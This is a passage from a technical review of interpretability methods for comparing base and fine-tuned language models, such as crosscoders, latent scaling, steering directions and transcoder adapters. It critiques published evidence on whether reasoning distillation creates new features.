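| Gemma-2-2B, chat then medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

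The limit of 0.6 is lenient, since the feature in the shrinkage example, with a ratio of 0.33, would pass. With a limit of 0.2, only 13 features of the L1 crosscoder for Gemma's chat model passed, compared with 301 for BatchTopK. So BatchTopK produced fewer false labels and found more features specific to the chat model, including many that the comparison of lengths had not labelled chat-only.

Minder and colleagues also tested the labels without latent scaling. They added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the modified activations through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions were to the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by the difference in length. With BatchTopK, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. With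 L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

Some of the BatchTopK features are also quite specific. One had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", which fits a feature for questions about the model's own experiences.

A BatchTopK crosscoder can still miss new features, because it selects features by their combined value for both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one. The zeros in the last two rows therefore don't rule out new features from medical training or reinforcement learning. Even for Gemma's chat model, much of the difference was outside the dictionary. Over full responses, adding all the features closed 59% of the gap, but replacing only the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct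 closed slightly more.

The last row is the closest to a test on reasoning models, but it compares a distilled model with its successor. Both had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the comparison can't show what distillation added to the base model.

### Unique features in distilled Qwen models

Baek and Tegmark compared distilled models with their base models by training crosscoders with 32,768 features on three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the versions that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Half of the 400 million training tokens came from R1's reasoning traces and half from general text. They scored each feature by $r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the length of the feature's direction in the distilled model divided by the length of its direction in the base model. A score of 0.5 means the feature is shared, and a score of 1 means it is unique to the distilled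 model.

Most features scored close to 0.5. Baek and Tegmark had GPT-4o-mini describe the 100 highest-scoring features, which included features for self-reflection and checking calculations. However, sorting the features by score would produce a top 100 even if none were unique to the fine-tuned model.

Their loss has the same L1 penalty that caused the false labels in Gemma and Llama. They published about a month before Minder and colleagues described latent scaling, and supported their claim with steering and ablation, which would not detect shrinkage or splitting. Their unique features are therefore unconfirmed. Between 50% and 98% of such labels were false in the L1 crosscoders that Minder and colleagues tested, so a large part of the list could be wrong.

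Baek and Tegmark observed that some of the 100 features at the base model's end of the scale were also active on reasoning text, as we would expect if the crosscoder had split shared properties. They suggest that these features only detect the word "wait", because steering with them didn't make the base model correct itself, ablating them had little effect, and the base model rarely corrects itself anyway. But these reasons concern how the base model uses the direction, and it could represent a property without using it to choose the next word.

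The choice of features also partly explains the ablation results. Removing features with a score above 0.5 made the distilled model much less likely to write words such as "wait" and "therefore", but hardly changed the base model. All these features have a longer direction in the distilled model, so removing them makes a larger edit there. Removing features with scores just below 0.5 would have been a useful comparison.

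Baek and Tegmark report that the average score was highest for the 14B pair, and suggest that larger distilled models may have more unique features. A difference in activation scale could also raise the average. If every activation in the distilled model were 20% longer, all the shared features would score about 0.55. Minder and colleagues saw such a shift in Gemma, whose chat version has longer activations.

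### Retraining a dictionary in stages

Galichin and colleagues tested whether their 46 reasoning features exist in the base model, using a method without paired directions. They trained a dictionary on Llama-3.1-8B with general text, then continued training it in two stages. One stage changed the text to R1's reasoning traces, and the other changed the model to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They ran the stages in both orders, and each stage used 30% as many tokens as training from scratch. They counted a reasoning feature as present if any feature in the retrained dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

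| | General text | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 4% |
| Distilled model | 0% | 60% or 51% |

Changing the text first gives the 60% figure, and changing the model first gives the 51% figure. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features emerge only after reasoning training.

The 46 features came from a dictionary trained on the distilled model, but none of them appeared when the researchers trained a new dictionary on the same model with general text (bottom left cell). A dictionary can therefore miss a feature that the model has because of the text used to train the dictionary. The 0% for the base model on general text therefore doesn't show whether the base model lacks these features.

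The comparison between 4% and 51% is better evidence. Both cells use the same text, and both dictionaries had one stage of training on it, so more training on reasoning traces doesn't explain the gap. The second dictionary also had an extra stage on general text. But a missing match is weak evidence that the base model lacks the property, because the method failed to find 40% to 49% of the features even with the right model and text.

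The base model may also represent some of these properties weakly. Galichin and colleagues trained their autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which can remove a weak feature from an ordinary dictionary just as it removes a weak base direction from a crosscoder. They also warn that the cutoff of 0.7 could miss a feature whose direction rotated during fine-tuning. Running the same count on features unrelated to reasoning would be a useful control. If most of those also disappeared in the base model, the result would be weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

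### A base-model direction that causes backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the same two Llama models and reached a different conclusion. They looked for a direction related to backtracking without training any dictionary:

1. Generate reasoning traces with the distilled model for 300 prompts, and have GPT-4o mark where the model backtracks.
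2. Run the same traces through one of the models and record its activations at layer 10.
3. Average the activations on tokens roughly 8 to 13 places before a backtracking event, and subtract the average for comparable positions throughout the traces.

Ward and colleagues computed one direction from the base model's activations and another from the distilled model's. Adding either direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and about equally often. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning gave a new use to a representation the base model already had.

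Ward and colleagues found no significant positive overlap between the base model's backtracking direction and the output weights for "wait" and "but", so the direction doesn't simply promote the word "wait". Directions for deduction and for setting up a problem had much smaller effects on the distilled model. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often, so some of this behaviour is easy to provoke, but the backtracking direction had a clearly larger effect.

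The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that both capture the same representation. But the averages come from the same tokens in two models with the same coordinates, so we would expect a high similarity for almost any property of the text. The base direction accounts for only $0.74^2$, or about 55%, of the squared length of the distilled one. Steering with the part that makes up the other 45% would show whether fine-tuning added something that also causes backtracking.

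Nobody knows what the direction represents in the base model. It is active on many tokens in varied contexts, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it and sometimes doesn't backtrack when it is active. The label "backtracking feature" would therefore be spurious for the base model. Ward and colleagues present the direction mainly as proof, from one pair of models, that such reusable directions exist, and they suspect it is one of several that work together.

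This is consistent with the 4% in Galichin and colleagues' table. Their features were chosen for being active near ten particular words, so they are unlikely to include a direction that is active almost everywhere, and the two groups worked at different layers. A similarity of 0.74 would also have barely passed the 0.7 cutoff.

### Transcoder adapters and the 8% figure

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, looked for new computation instead of new directions. Ward is an author of both papers, so they aren't independent. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a feedforward block, predicting the block's output from its input. Hu and colleagues trained theirs to imitate only the difference between the two models' blocks:

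$$\text{block}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{block}_{\text{distilled}}(x)$$

Here $T$ is the adapter, which has 8,192 features at each of 28 layers. Everything outside the feedforward blocks, including attention (which moves information between tokens), comes from the distilled model.

Without the adapters, the combination of base-model blocks and distilled attention showed little sign of reasoning, and its most likely next token differed from the distilled model's 28.5% of the time. With the adapters, the disagreement fell to 9–14%, and the combined model wrote traces as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that distillation had added.

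Hu and colleagues then had a language model classify 7,000 of the features by the text that activates them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. They write in the abstract that only 8% "have activating examples directly related to reasoning behaviors" (8.6% in the body of the paper).

The 8% is a share of features and doesn't measure how much of what distillation changed is due to reasoning, because a few features can have a large effect. Hu and colleagues selected 5,623 features, 2.4% of the total, that either promote hesitation words or are active mainly on formatting tokens, such as those that mark the user's turn and the start of the model's reasoning. When they removed these features, the model wrote "wait" 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens instead of 5.5, and its average response shrank from 7,800 tokens to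 3,500.

The text that activates a feature may also not show what the feature does. When Hu and colleagues started with no adapter features and added only those that promote hesitation words, the model wrote "wait" 1.5 times per 1,000 tokens. Adding only the formatting features gave 0.2, but adding both groups gave 8.2. Someone reading the passages that activate a formatting feature would see only formatting and have no reason to connect the feature with reasoning. Hu and colleagues call their feature counts a rough proxy, but use them to suggest that distillation added more domain knowledge than reasoning-specific mechanisms. The high share of technical features may partly reflect the curated reasoning traces on which they trained the adapters and collected the examples.

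The 8% figure also doesn't establish whether the features are new. Every adapter feature is new computation by construction, but its input may be something the base model already represented. Hu and colleagues point out that the examples that activate a feature can't show whether this is so.

Hu and colleagues have more direct evidence for hesitation. In one example, the model had correctly worked out that the answer to a competition problem was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". They traced the contributions to this prediction. The features that promoted "Wait" depended mostly on the input tokens as processed by the rest of the network, and very little on other adapter features, apart from some on formatting tokens. They found no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no features that checked the answer.

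Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses base-model representations for backtracking. However, the rest of the network includes the distilled model's attention, which fine-tuning also changed. Some of the input to the hesitation features could therefore be new, but the adapters can't show this because they cover only the feedforward blocks.

### New directions and new uses

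The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new feature. Fine-tuning can create a direction, make an existing direction active on different tokens, or change what the model does when that direction is active. Galichin and colleagues tested for new directions. Ward and colleagues found an existing direction that had a new effect, and most of what Hu and colleagues describe is new computation, whatever its inputs. A distilled model could contain all three kinds of change.

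Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish a new direction from an old one that is active on different tokens. In their L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. The chat model may have used an existing direction in new contexts, but latent scaling would still give a ratio near 0 because it uses only the tokens where the chat-only feature is active.

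Latent scaling would still be a good next test for the 46 features from Galichin and colleagues, and it doesn't require a new dictionary. A researcher could run reasoning traces through both Llama models, take the feature activations from the distilled model, and fit each feature to both models' centred activations at layer 19. A ratio near 1 would show that the base model's activations already extend about as far along the feature's direction on the same tokens. If the ratio was near 0, the researcher would still have to read the passages where the base model's activations extend furthest along that direction, to check whether the base model uses it for something else.
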